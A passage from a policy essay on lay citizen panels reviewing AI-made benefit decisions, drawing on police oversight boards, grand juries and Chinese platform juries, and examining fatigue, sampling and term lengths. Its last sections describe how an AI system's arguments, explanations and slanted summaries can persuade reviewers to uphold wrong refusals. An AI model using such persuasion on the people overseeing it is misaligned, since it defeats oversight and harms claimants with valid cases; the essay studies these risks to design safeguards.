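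The code leaves much of the design to each force. In some places panel members choose the records or draw them at random, and in others the police choose. Even a thoughtful, independent panel can learn little if an officer has picked its files. The panels also see only the searches that officers recorded. Most can offer only feedback, which the force may or may not pass on to the officer. In Northamptonshire, police could make officers retrain before searching anyone again if the panel repeatedly judged that their records failed to show reasonable grounds. This may be a good model for dealing with a single repeated fault, because the panel's judgements about past records can change how officers carry out later searches.

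California's civil grand juries are closer to the proposal in form. The state constitution requires every county to summon a grand jury at least once a year. In most counties, 19 residents serve for a year and investigate local government. Selection is partly random, as people generally apply and judges screen them before a draw fills the seats. The screening favours people with spare time and an interest in public affairs, a bias that a compulsory draw would avoid.

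The juries choose their own subjects, may examine the county's public records and can seek subpoenas. They cannot give orders, but state law requires officials to respond to their reports. Elected county officers have 60 days to respond, and governing bodies, such as city councils, have 90. They must agree or disagree with each finding and explain any disagreement. For each recommendation, they must say that they have carried it out, will do so by a stated date or need up to six months to study it, or explain why they will not carry it out.

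An official can satisfy this law by refusing every recommendation, but the duty to respond still prevents what happened in New York, where the police could drop 993 cases without discussing any of them. The juries are weak at follow-up because each usually publishes near the end of its year. The answers arrive after its members have left, and the next jury has to decide whether to pursue them. A standing panel's permanent office could follow up on the answers instead.

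| | New York's board | English and Welsh panels | California's grand juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members | Politicians and the police commissioner | Varies, mostly volunteers | Judges screen applicants, then a draw |
| Who picks the cases | Complainants, then staff when money is short | The panel, chance or the police | The jury |
| Access to records | On request to the police | What the force shows them | Public records, with subpoenas available |
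| What the officials must do | Explain any lighter penalty | Usually nothing | Answer every finding in writing |

### Powers for an AI review panel

The panel first needs direct access to the logs, because its other powers are of little use without it. The system should automatically send the panel's office a copy of each decision's record as it makes the decision, so that nobody can delay a file or alter it after an appeal. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs of a high-risk system that are under their control for at least six months. This is too short for a panel with a backlog like New York's, where cases waited five months just to reach the members. The deployer should have to keep the logs, and a working copy of the version that made the decision, until the time for appeal has passed and any appeal is over. Any legal deadline should pause while the panel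 is waiting for a document the deployer has to provide.

The panel's office should also pick the cases, except those that claimants bring. For random checks, it needs a complete list of decisions, which it could compare with the agency's payment records to check that none is missing. If the agency chose the sample itself, it could leave out every file with a scanned letter without anyone outside noticing.

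A funding formula has to be enforceable. New York's charter requires the board's staff to equal at least 0.65% of the police department's headcount, but the council found in its response to the 2024 budget that the city was not meeting that minimum. A formula for an AI panel might tie the panel's budget to the number of decisions the system makes, so that the budget grows as the agency automates more. To make the formula enforceable, the law would have to let the panel's office go to court for the money, or bar the agency from issuing more automated refusals until it had paid.

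In New York, officers went unpunished if the police commissioner did nothing, so a commissioner could defeat a recommendation by leaving it unread. If the law had treated silence as acceptance, the recommended penalties in those 993 cases would have taken effect. An agency that will not accept binding verdicts could start with this rule, which is L2 on the scale from Ovadya and colleagues. It would have to issue any veto within, say, 30 days and address the facts of the case. The requirement to address the facts is necessary because New York's commissioner already has to explain lighter penalties in writing, and hundreds of cases were explained at once as "too close to the deadline".

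Binding verdicts are still better for the claimant, who needs the money and is not helped by a well-written refusal. They are also easier to justify here than in police discipline, because a wrong verdict against an officer can end a career, while sending a benefit claim back for a fresh decision does little harm. Recommendations about the whole system are different, because they can cost a great deal and affect people who are not at the hearing. For those, California's duty to answer each finding seems about right.

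### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Suppliers will object that logs reveal trade secrets. Source code and the model's internal settings may well be secret, but a panel rarely needs either. It needs to know the system's inputs and outputs, which documents the system failed to read, and what happens when somebody changes one fact and reruns the claim. The supplier could run such tests on its own computers while the panel's technician watches. Some secrets would still leak, since anyone who can test a system often enough can learn roughly how it works, but the office could limit the number of tests and bind its technicians to confidentiality. An agency could avoid most of these disputes by writing the panel's access into the purchase contract.

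Privacy is the more serious objection. One panel brings in 550 new people a year, and 21 panels would bring in 11,550, all of them reading strangers' medical records. Claimants who appeal can agree to this, but people whose files come up in a random check have not, and removing the name may not hide the identity of someone with a rare illness in a small town. Members could read files only on the office's screens, and a member who recognised the claimant would have to step aside. For random checks, staff could black out details that do not affect the decision, though this would take time. New York's police already do it with video, and the agreed time limit is 25 days for redacted footage instead of ten.

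The agency's employees also have privacy interests. New York's police union is suing the board for publishing what it calls inflammatory records of unproven allegations. An AI panel can largely avoid this kind of dispute by publishing its verdicts about the system without naming the officials who defended it.

Paying 11 panel members for five days a week over 50 weeks takes 2,750 days' pay. At an assumed €100 a day, that is €275,000 a year, or about €460 for each of the panel's 600 cases. The 21 panels needed to hear every appeal in the invented agency would cost about €5.8 million in members' pay alone, or €58 for each of its 100,000 refusals. Advocates, technicians and offices would probably cost more than the members. An agency could fairly reply that the same money would pay for many trained caseworkers. But the agency could avoid part of the cost by fixing faults that affect thousands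 of files, since each fault keeps producing appeals until it is fixed.

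## How workload, fatigue and experience change lay reviewers

A panel would cost less per case if its members heard more cases each week or served longer. But tired members may miss errors, and members who have heard hundreds of similar cases may stop looking for them. The largest record of lay people deciding one case after another comes from the Taobao Public Jury, which the Chinese company Alibaba set up in 2012 to settle disputes on its shopping sites.

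### Six million votes on shopping disputes

A typical dispute began when a buyer complained that goods did not match the seller's description and the seller refused a refund. The buyer could take the matter to customer service or to a jury of volunteers. Jurors had to have been members for a year, have a good credit record and pass an exam. They read both sides' evidence with the names removed and voted without discussing the case. For part of the period the first side to reach seven votes won, and at other times a side needed 16.

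Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, analysed more than 618,000 of these disputes from the 20 months to February 2018, in which 155,520 jurors cast 6.2 million votes. The median case took 73 minutes under the seven-vote rule and 22 hours under the 16-vote rule. Customer service usually needed three or four days. These times depend on how quickly votes arrived, so they don't measure how carefully jurors read.

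The median juror decided three cases in 20 months, while the busiest tenth cast more than 90% of the votes. The busiest 1%, about 1,555 people, cast more than 70%, or an average of roughly 2,800 votes each. A standing panel that relied on volunteers and set no limit on service could also come to depend on a small, stable group of regulars, whom a deployer could then try to win over.

Sellers complained that the juries favoured buyers, who made up 80% of jurors. They were partly right. In the same case, a juror who was a seller was about four percentage points more likely than a buyer to vote for the seller, a relative difference of about 10%, since sellers received about 40% of all votes. Among jurors with no experience, the gap was 23 points. The median vote came from a juror who had already voted on more than 10,000 cases, and at that level of experience the gap was about one point. The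 gap also narrowed as individual jurors gained experience, so the most biased jurors leaving cannot fully explain the change.

In simulations by Kwan and colleagues, the bias changed the verdict in at most about 2% of cases, because experienced jurors cast most of the votes and most cases were not close. The bias was about a third larger in cases where the first few jurors had split.

When Taobao showed returning jurors how their last batch of cases had ended, those who saw their own side lose more often than they thought it should then leaned further towards that side. A typical (one standard deviation) gap between the results and what they thought was right increased this lean by about six percentage points. A panel's office would probably want to tell members what became of their verdicts, but explaining why a court reversed a particular verdict would be safer than sending a tally of wins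 and losses.

The study is limited as evidence about AI review because its jurors had volunteered and nobody knew the correct outcome of any case. Jurors with experience of 10,000 cases were less partisan than beginners, but they may not have been more accurate. Kwan and colleagues also found that experienced jurors voted with the majority more often, which could come from skill or from learning how other jurors usually vote.

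The jury's first cases were closer to AI review than the ones in this study, because jurors were reviewing the decisions of the organisation that had recruited them. According to *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, jurors began with complaints from merchants who thought Taobao had penalised them unfairly, and took on buyers' complaints only in June 2013. Alibaba says that jurors' feedback led it to change more than 140 policies. For example, Taobao stopped penalising merchants for refusing orders below their minimum quantity after it turned out that its software gave them no way to state the minimum. A panel reviewing AI decisions would hope for similar changes when it found a fault that affected thousands of files. No one appears to have published the votes in the merchants' cases, so it is unknown how often jurors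 sided against Taobao.

### What became of the platform juries

Sources disagree about the Taobao jury's current status. An undated editor's note on Alizila's article says the programme no longer handles customer disputes and now collects volunteers' feedback on counterfeit goods and other brand protection issues. Liu, in *You Be the Judge*, reports that the main Taobao site used the jury widely by 2020 and that Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, now uses it frequently. Lin (2025), in *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market*, says Taobao's dispute systems still work much as they did, but relies mainly on research from 2021. Perhaps the juries have largely moved from Taobao to Xianyu.

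User juries are spreading on Chinese shopping sites, according to *电商平台大众评审机制兴起 “赛博判官”如何主持正义* (中新网 [China News Service], 2026). Courts have begun to enforce their verdicts. In September 2026 the Beijing Internet Court published a case about a marketplace for commemorative coins. Randomly invited jurors had voted seven to one for a seller, but the marketplace overturned the vote and forced the seller to accept a return and pay a refund. The court held that this was a breach of contract, according to *平台推翻“评判官”7:1 评定结果强制卖家退货退款，法院判平台违约* (IT之家, 2026). A deployer that promised claimants a binding panel might face similar lawsuits if it ignored the verdicts.

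From 2012, the social network Weibo ran a jury that decided complaints about users' posts. Zhao and Hu (2025) traced its history through millions of public records in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo’s Community-driven Content Moderation System*. About 76,000 people served. Each had 24 hours to vote and had to add a written reason, which provides an unusual measure of effort.

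Zhao and Hu scored each reason by its rarity. A reason that makes up a share *p* of all reasons scores −log₂ *p* bits, so original sentences score higher than stock phrases. The most common reason, "Decide.", appeared more than 1.2 million times, nearly a quarter of the total, and scored 2.12 bits. A reason that appeared only once scored 22.14 bits.

Average scores fell over time in every group of jurors, and dedication had faded after about a year. By 2013 more and more jurors were typing a space or a random punctuation mark, and users who complained were winning a growing share of their cases. Tired jurors seem to have been approving whatever reached them, though the cases had also changed. By late 2013 most cases concerned abuse and harassment, which may have been easier to decide and needed less explanation.

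Weibo quietly suspended the jury in 2014. The reasons remain unclear, though Zhao and Hu suspect tighter internet regulation. The company brought the jury back in 2021 with less authority, under rules that require jurors to accept Weibo's management and instructions.

Weibo's later recruits also wrote less from the start, and they seem to have adopted the habits of existing jurors. This should worry the designers of a rotating panel, because rotation brings in people who are not yet tired but cannot by itself restore standards once "Decide." has become a normal thing to write. The office could watch for this by checking whether members' written reasons still mention facts from the file.

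Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has the largest of these schemes. In *How Millions of Douyin Users Decide What Stays and What Disappears* (Guan, 2025), a reporter describes passing a multiple-choice test and joining 5.96 million other reviewers. Each day, Douyin showed the reporter 20 short videos and asked whether it should recommend them to others. About half of the first 140 videos were too ambiguous to judge, and many made factual claims that an ordinary user could not check. In one case, 64% of reviewers approved a video that blamed a failed SpaceX test on a takeover by Indian engineers. Reviewers also often seemed to judge whether Douyin should delete a video rather than whether it should recommend it.

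Douyin treats jurors' votes as advisory, so a careless vote does little harm. In *Digital Jurors*, Yu (2025) interviewed 15 Douyin and Weibo jurors and found that they felt a sense of civic duty, but that the work had partly become entertainment or a series of tiny tasks. Jurors on these platforms do not confer. A review panel member would sit with ten colleagues and face the claimant, which should make it harder to lose focus. Random checks of paper files would be more like jury work on Douyin, because no claimant would be present.

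### Stress, refusal and dropout

People who never asked to serve may find the work a burden. According to Japan's Supreme Court, the country's mixed courts excused about half of the candidates for lay seats in 2009 and about two-thirds in 2018. Over the same period, attendance among those summoned to selection hearings fell from over 80% to under 70%. Yet in the Supreme Court's surveys, more than 95% of those who served called it a good experience, because most people who expected to hate it had been excused or had not attended.

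A woman who served as a lay judge in a murder trial in Fukushima in 2013 developed acute stress disorder after seeing photographs of the victims. She sued the state and lost. Benefit files contain few such photographs, but a panel that reviews medical priority scores might learn months later that a patient it turned down has died. The office should warn members about distressing material and offer them counselling after they leave.

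Excusing people also undermines a compulsory draw. If the office excused two-thirds of those it called, it would need to call 1,650 people a year to fill 550 places. The third who served would tend to have understanding employers and nobody to look after at home.

Some people drop out of citizens' assemblies after agreeing to take part. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compiled records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education were more likely to drop out. The likely causes, such as illness, a cancelled babysitter or an extra shift, are harder to cope with on little money. Many of those who drop out therefore resemble the people most likely to depend on a benefits agency.

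Organisers usually keep alternates on standby, and some simply select a second complete panel. The difficulty is that they must choose the alternates before anyone knows who will be missing. Assos and colleagues propose a method with three steps:

1. Estimate each member's chance of dropping out from past assemblies, using traits such as age and education.
2. Simulate the first day several hundred times, with a different random set of absences each time.
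3. Pick the group of alternates that, averaged over all the simulations, brings the assembly closest to its quotas for each trait.

In tests on three American assemblies, the method needed only half as many alternates as panel members to do as well as an organiser who could pick replacements after seeing who was absent. That test assumed the estimated chances of dropping out were exactly right. When the researchers used the actual absences, no method was clearly best, and a simpler version that gave everyone the same chance of dropping out did better in two of the three assemblies. The estimates came from patchy records, since most of the 25 assemblies had not recorded the same traits.

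A standing panel would have better data, because it would record the same traits for 550 people every year. It could also draw substitutes from the people already due to serve the following week, a pool that an assembly lacks. It would need only a few alternates. If each person has a 10% chance of not turning up, calling 11 people fills an 11-person panel only 31% of the time, while calling 13 fills it 87% of the time and calling 14 fills it 96% of the time.

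### Do tired reviewers decide differently?

The best-known evidence on fatigue concerns professional judges, and researchers dispute it. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, a study of more than 1,100 rulings by judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges ruled in prisoners' favor about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers suggested that tired judges choose the easy option of leaving a prisoner where he is.

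Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases did not come up in random order. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who tend to lose, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern survived when they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce much of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will mostly hear short, unfavourable ones at the end of the session.

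The fall from 65% to nearly zero therefore probably overstates the effect of fatigue. But the study is still relevant to a review panel, because the easy option in the disability case is to uphold the refusal. The office could easily put cases in random order within each day, which would protect claimants from an unlucky slot. After a few hundred cases, this would also show whether claimants whose cases come late in the day fare worse.

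Repeated service can tire lay reviewers and may also make them harsher, though its effects are not consistent. In a study of Kentucky trials in the 1980s, Ronald Dillehay and Michael Nietzel found that juries with more members who had served before convicted somewhat more often. Critics have long complained that England's magistrates, lay volunteers who sit part-time for years, also become readier to convict, but magistrates and juries hear such different cases that comparing their conviction rates proves little. On the FDA's device panels, experience was associated with more votes against approval, while in German administrative courts it did not make lay judges' dissents more likely to succeed. The most likely risk is that experienced reviewers come to recognise a type of case and stop reading the individual file.

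A panel with a heavier workload can notice a smaller share of wrong decisions and still find more of them in total. Suppose members who hear 12 cases a week notice 80% of wrong decisions. If they heard 20 cases, they would need to notice only 48% to find as many errors per week, since 12 × 0.8 and 20 × 0.48 both equal 9.6. Missing a larger share might be acceptable in random checks, which aim to detect faults in the system. It is unfair in an appeal, because a claimant whose error goes unnoticed doesn't benefit from the errors the panel finds in other people's files.

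### How many cases a panel must check

Random checks only work if a panel looks at enough files. If a share *q* of decisions is wrong and members notice a share *s* of the wrong ones, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* random files is

1 − (1 − *qs*)^*n*.

If 1% of decisions are wrong and panel members notice every error, reviewing 299 files gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If each panel of 11 reviews 20 files, that takes 15 panels, or 165 people. If members notice only half of the errors, the same 95% chance takes 598 files and 330 people.

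| Share of decisions wrong | Files, panels and people if members notice every error | The same if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 files, 3 panels, 33 people | 119 files, 6 panels, 66 people |
| 1% | 299 files, 15 panels, 165 people | 598 files, 30 panels, 330 people |
| 0.1% | 2,995 files, 150 panels, 1,650 people | 5,990 files, 300 panels, 3,300 people |

A panel that trains on Monday would have to review five files a day to finish 20 a week, compared with the invented panel's three a day. That may be realistic when there is no claimant to hear. At the invented panel's pace of 12 cases a week, one panel would need about a year to review 598 files.

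Finding one error shows that the system can fail but not how often. To estimate a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point, an auditor would need about 1,500 files, or 76 panels, even if members never made a mistake. Lay panels are an expensive way to measure rare errors, and trained assessors or automated tests would do most of that work more cheaply. Panels come across errors sooner when they are more common. In an agency where 5% of refusals are wrong, as in the earlier illustration, three panels would probably come across a wrong refusal within a week.

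Suppose members also object to 2% of correct decisions. If 299 files included three wrong decisions, members would object to those three and to about six correct ones. Two out of three objections would then be mistaken, so somebody would have to recheck every file members had objected to before the agency changed its system.

Rare errors also make it harder to concentrate. When 1% of decisions are wrong, 82% of panels that check 20 files will see no mistakes. Members who find nothing on Tuesday or Wednesday may reasonably expect to find nothing on Thursday, and become more likely to miss an error. The office could counter this by mixing in a few old files with known errors and telling members on the first morning that it does so. If each of the 15 panels received two such files and members caught the errors in 15 of the 30, the true detection rate would probably be between about 32% and 68%.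 This estimate is rough, but the office would need it to tell which column of the table applied.

### One week, three weeks or a year

Short terms limit both fatigue and capture, but reviewers build more skill when they serve longer. The Taobao figures suggest how much skill they might gain from the extra time. The next table uses the curve that Kwan and colleagues fitted to the voting gap between buyers and sellers. The gap starts at about 23 points, and the table treats each hearing as equal to one Taobao case.

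| Length of service | People needed each year | Cases each | Gap left at the end of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 550 | 12 | about 14 points |
| Three weeks | about 183 | 36 | about 12 points |
| One year | 11 | 600 | about 7 points |

Much of the improvement comes in the first dozen cases, and tripling the term adds little. However, the researchers chose a type of curve that falls fastest at the start, so its exact shape is not very reliable. Reviewers may also learn more from a two-hour hearing with discussion than from an evening of reviewing photographs of faulty shoes. The table gives reason to doubt year-long service, which would make 11 people known to every supplier in return for a moderate gain in even-handedness.

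With overlapping three-week terms, the compromise adapted from Leipold's juries, seven or eight of the 11 members would already know the rules when a case began. But they would pass on their shortcuts as well as their knowledge to newcomers, as Weibo's jurors seem to have done. In Gothenburg, inexperienced lay judges were also the most easily swayed by a committed colleague. If members write down their views before discussion, newcomers at least form an opinion before a third-week member tells them how such cases usually go.

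Another option is to keep terms short for most members and send the difficult cases to experienced ones. Kwan and colleagues simulated several versions for Taobao:

| Change to the seven-vote rule | Verdicts affected by bias |
|---|---|
| Require 16 votes instead of seven | 5% to 17% fewer |
| After a 3–2 split in the first five votes, let only experienced jurors cast the rest | 41% to 71% fewer |
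| The same, and leave unanimous cases to beginners | 39% to 63% fewer |
| Let beginners cast the first five votes in every case | 10% to 54% more |
| Recruit new jurors twice as fast | 15% to 17% more |

The ranges depend on whether the buyers or the sellers are biased. Enlarging the jury helped little because the regulars voted first and the additional votes came from less practiced jurors. The third version did nearly as well as the second and gave beginners simple cases to learn on.

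The simulation counted jurors as experienced only after about 5,460 cases, which would take a panel member hearing 12 a week about nine years. On a panel, only people in their third week or people who had agreed to come back could count as experienced. Those who come back are volunteers, which brings the risks of self-selection, and a supplier could find out who they are. The office could reduce both problems by drawing returning members by lot from everyone who has served in the past two years and by limiting each person to one return.

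The first panel's vote should determine whether a case goes to a second panel, so that staff cannot steer cases to particular reviewers by calling them hard. For example, any six-to-five verdict could be reheard. On Taobao, about 18% of cases split three to two. If the same share split six to five here, a panel hearing 600 cases a year would send on about 110. Rehearing those would take another nine weeks of panel time, and the claimants would have to wait.

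One-week terms seem long enough for random checks, where a fresh eye matters more than familiarity with the rules. The case for overlapping three-week terms is stronger in appeals, where members must apply a points system to somebody's medical history. Nobody has measured whether the longer term makes verdicts more accurate. An agency running 21 panels could find out within a year by randomly assigning each panel one of the two terms and giving them all the same old files with known errors.

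## Can an AI system persuade the people who review it?

Panel members who are rested and have a complete file may still uphold a wrong refusal if somebody argues for it well enough, and AI systems now argue very well. An AI system could influence a panel in three ways. The system that made the decision might argue its case in a live exchange with the members. It might only write the reasons for the decision, or the summary that members read before the file. Or the agency's official might appear alone and present a defence that a separate chatbot prepared.

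A panel can easily rule out live argument by refusing to question the system directly. Written reasons are much harder to avoid, because the claimant's advocate needs them to find faults in the decision. A defence prepared by a chatbot is the hardest to police, because the official can memorise it beforehand.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with people who debate competitively or argue for a living. The analysis covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid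 research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The next table gives the average shift in ratings that each group produced, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament for ordinary people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
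| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They improved so little that the change could be due to chance. The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a canvasser.

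The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. In that study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated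 the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative.

People may also resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in trying to change it. Panel members who thought this about a benefits system would stop questioning it when the claimant needed them to continue.

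### From political opinions to verdicts

Large persuasive effects are hard to find outside experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

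Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make anyone listen to a whole argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence of such effects outside experiments. Neither point offers much reassurance about a review panel, because its members have to hear the agency's case to the end. Their situation is closer to the open conversation than to the eight weeks of hints.

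In other ways, a hearing should be safer than a chat about politics. Panel members can check what they hear against the medical letters in a disability claim, whereas most policy questions have no right answer to look up. Participants in the political experiments heard only one side, but in a hearing an advocate attacks what the other side has said. Members must also justify their verdict in writing, and they know that a stranger's income depends on their vote, while giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little.

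It is hard to tell from the size of the political effects how much verdicts would change. A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale would leave most strong opinions on the same side, but a panel must vote yes or no, and a small shift can decide a close case. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from about 13 points to about 2, but a claimant's panel may vote the same afternoon, before the effect has faded.

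### One AI advocate or two

Experiments on questions with known answers are a better guide to what might happen at a hearing. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They first answered alone. They then questioned either two AI advocates who took opposite sides or one who argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time, and answered again.

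Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two advocates and fell from 61% to 60% with one. The average changed little with one advocate because large gains and losses, which depended on who was right to begin with, nearly cancelled out.

| Person's first answer | Right at the end, if the lone advocate was right | Right at the end, if the lone advocate was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 49% |
| Wrong | 75% | 19% |

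Thus about half of the people who had been right changed their answer after hearing a wrong advocate. If panel members reacted as these participants did, members who are right 60% of the time on their own would be right only roughly 37% of the time after hearing a lone AI defend a wrong refusal (0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.19). If that figure is rounded to 40%, the majority formula from the discussion of juries gives a panel of 11 about a 25% chance of reaching the right verdict, down from 75%.

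If the refusal was correct, the same AI would raise each member's accuracy from 60% to about 84%. In the invented agency, 76% of appeals concern correct refusals, so average accuracy across all appeals would rise to about 72%. An office that counted only correct verdicts would conclude that the AI had improved the panel, although it had made things much worse for every claimant with a good case. Anyone measuring a panel's accuracy should therefore report results for wrong and correct refusals separately.

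A newer study used stronger models and found the same difference between one advocate and two. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two AI advocates raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. After an exchange with one advocate, accuracy was 49%, about the same as before. The debate group started with lower accuracy and so had more room to improve, which makes it fairer to compare the final figures than the gains.

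A final accuracy of 58% is not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Debate worked best when the advocates could see a text that the judge could not, and one study found that it helped only if the advocates were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A hearing probably meets these conditions for questions about the file, which both advocates have read more closely than the panel members. It may not meet them for questions such as how much pain a claimant is in, because only the claimant knows.

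### Does discussion correct the error or spread it?

Discussion might correct mistakes caused by a persuasive AI, or it might let one persuaded member convince the others. In a small test by Carro and colleagues, some participants read the AI debate, answered alone, and then discussed the question in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, so talking did not measurably correct or spread their mistakes. Combining individual votes without discussion gave 62.5%, or 65% when votes were weighted by confidence.

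Eleven people who have spent days together and can reread the file might do better than strangers in a ten-minute chat, but they might also defer to one another more. The same researchers ran panels of AI models in place of people and found strong conformity. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one only 9% of the time. In panels of seven varied judges, they abandoned a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. Requiring three identical judges to agree lowered the share of correct verdicts from 49% to 44%.

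AI models are poor stand-ins for a bus driver and a shop manager, so these figures are weak evidence at best, but they add to the other reasons for drawing members from varied backgrounds and not requiring unanimity. A panel could also take its final vote by secret ballot, so that members who still think the refusal was wrong don't have to defend that view against ten colleagues.

### Explanations of wrong decisions

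An AI can mislead people through a written explanation alone, and every file would contain one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

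Neutral explanations made people follow the AI's predictions more often, whether right or wrong, so their accuracy did not improve. Versions written to be extremely persuasive worked less well, perhaps because people found the exaggeration off-putting. A deployer who wanted reviewers to uphold its refusals would therefore do better with the calm, reasonable tone of most official letters.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. People followed correct advice 70% of the time without explanations and 75% of the time with them. They overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People accepted most of the wrong advice even without explanations, which may matter more than the change.

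Lack of training seems to make this somewhat worse. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared decisions about tutoring made by trained tutors and by people recruited online. When the AI gave a wrong answer without reasons, 66% of the tutors' decisions were wrong, compared with 76% of the online recruits'. When it gave written reasons for a wrong answer, the two groups did not differ significantly. Trained reviewers would therefore have at most a modest advantage, which fits the earlier evidence of automation bias among professionals.

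Explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. On logic questions from the American law school entrance test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people were right 72.5% of the time with an AI explanation and 48.5% with only the AI's answer. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. But people with explanations still corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

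The most likely reason for the difference is that some explanations are easier to check than others. People can test an argument in a logic puzzle using only what is on the page, but they can't work out by reasoning alone whether a particular student passed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task from scratch.

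In the disability case, a member could check a statement that the physiotherapist recorded a thirty-minute walk on 3 March by turning to the note. To check a statement that no other evidence contradicts the note, the member would have to read the whole file, and in this case the statement would be false. The office could require a page reference for every fact in the system's reasons and tell members to treat any claim that evidence doesn't exist as unproven until somebody has searched for it.

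### Summaries and prepared defences

A summary is more dangerous than an explanation in one respect, because members may not realise that it contains an argument. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured changes in sentiment between texts and their AI summaries, and found that the models altered the framing in about 22% of instances and gave too much weight to the beginning of the text in about 6%. If a disability file opens with the agency's own assessment, a summary with this second bias would give that assessment too much weight.

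Checking each sentence of a summary against the file would not always reveal the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-stakes settings, points out that a summary in which every statement is true can still reverse the meaning of its source by leaving something out. It cites research on AI-written clinical summaries that found omissions at a rate of 3.45% and invented content at 1.47%. The warehouse worker's problem was also an omission, since a summary could describe the physiotherapist's note accurately and still cause her claim to fail by not mentioning the consultant.

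Chatbots also slant summaries when told whom they are working for. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) asked AI models to summarise legal material for people in different roles, and found that the role affected which facts the summary included and how favourable it was. A human lawyer would do the same, and a panel expects an advocate to be partisan. But an agency official could now use a chatbot to produce a long, polished defence in minutes for each of a panel's 600 cases a year, while the claimant's advocate still has to read the file.

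Some of the content may be false without the official knowing. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court case in which a lawyer's filing cited cases that did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later set aside. Since a judge missed invented precedents, a lay panel could also miss an invented rule about back injuries.

Requiring the official to disclose chatbot use would do little about this. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, and Tomaino's participants argued back less when they knew they faced an AI. Disclosure would still show the claimant's advocate where to look for errors, which may be reason enough to require it.

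### Voting before seeing the AI's reasons

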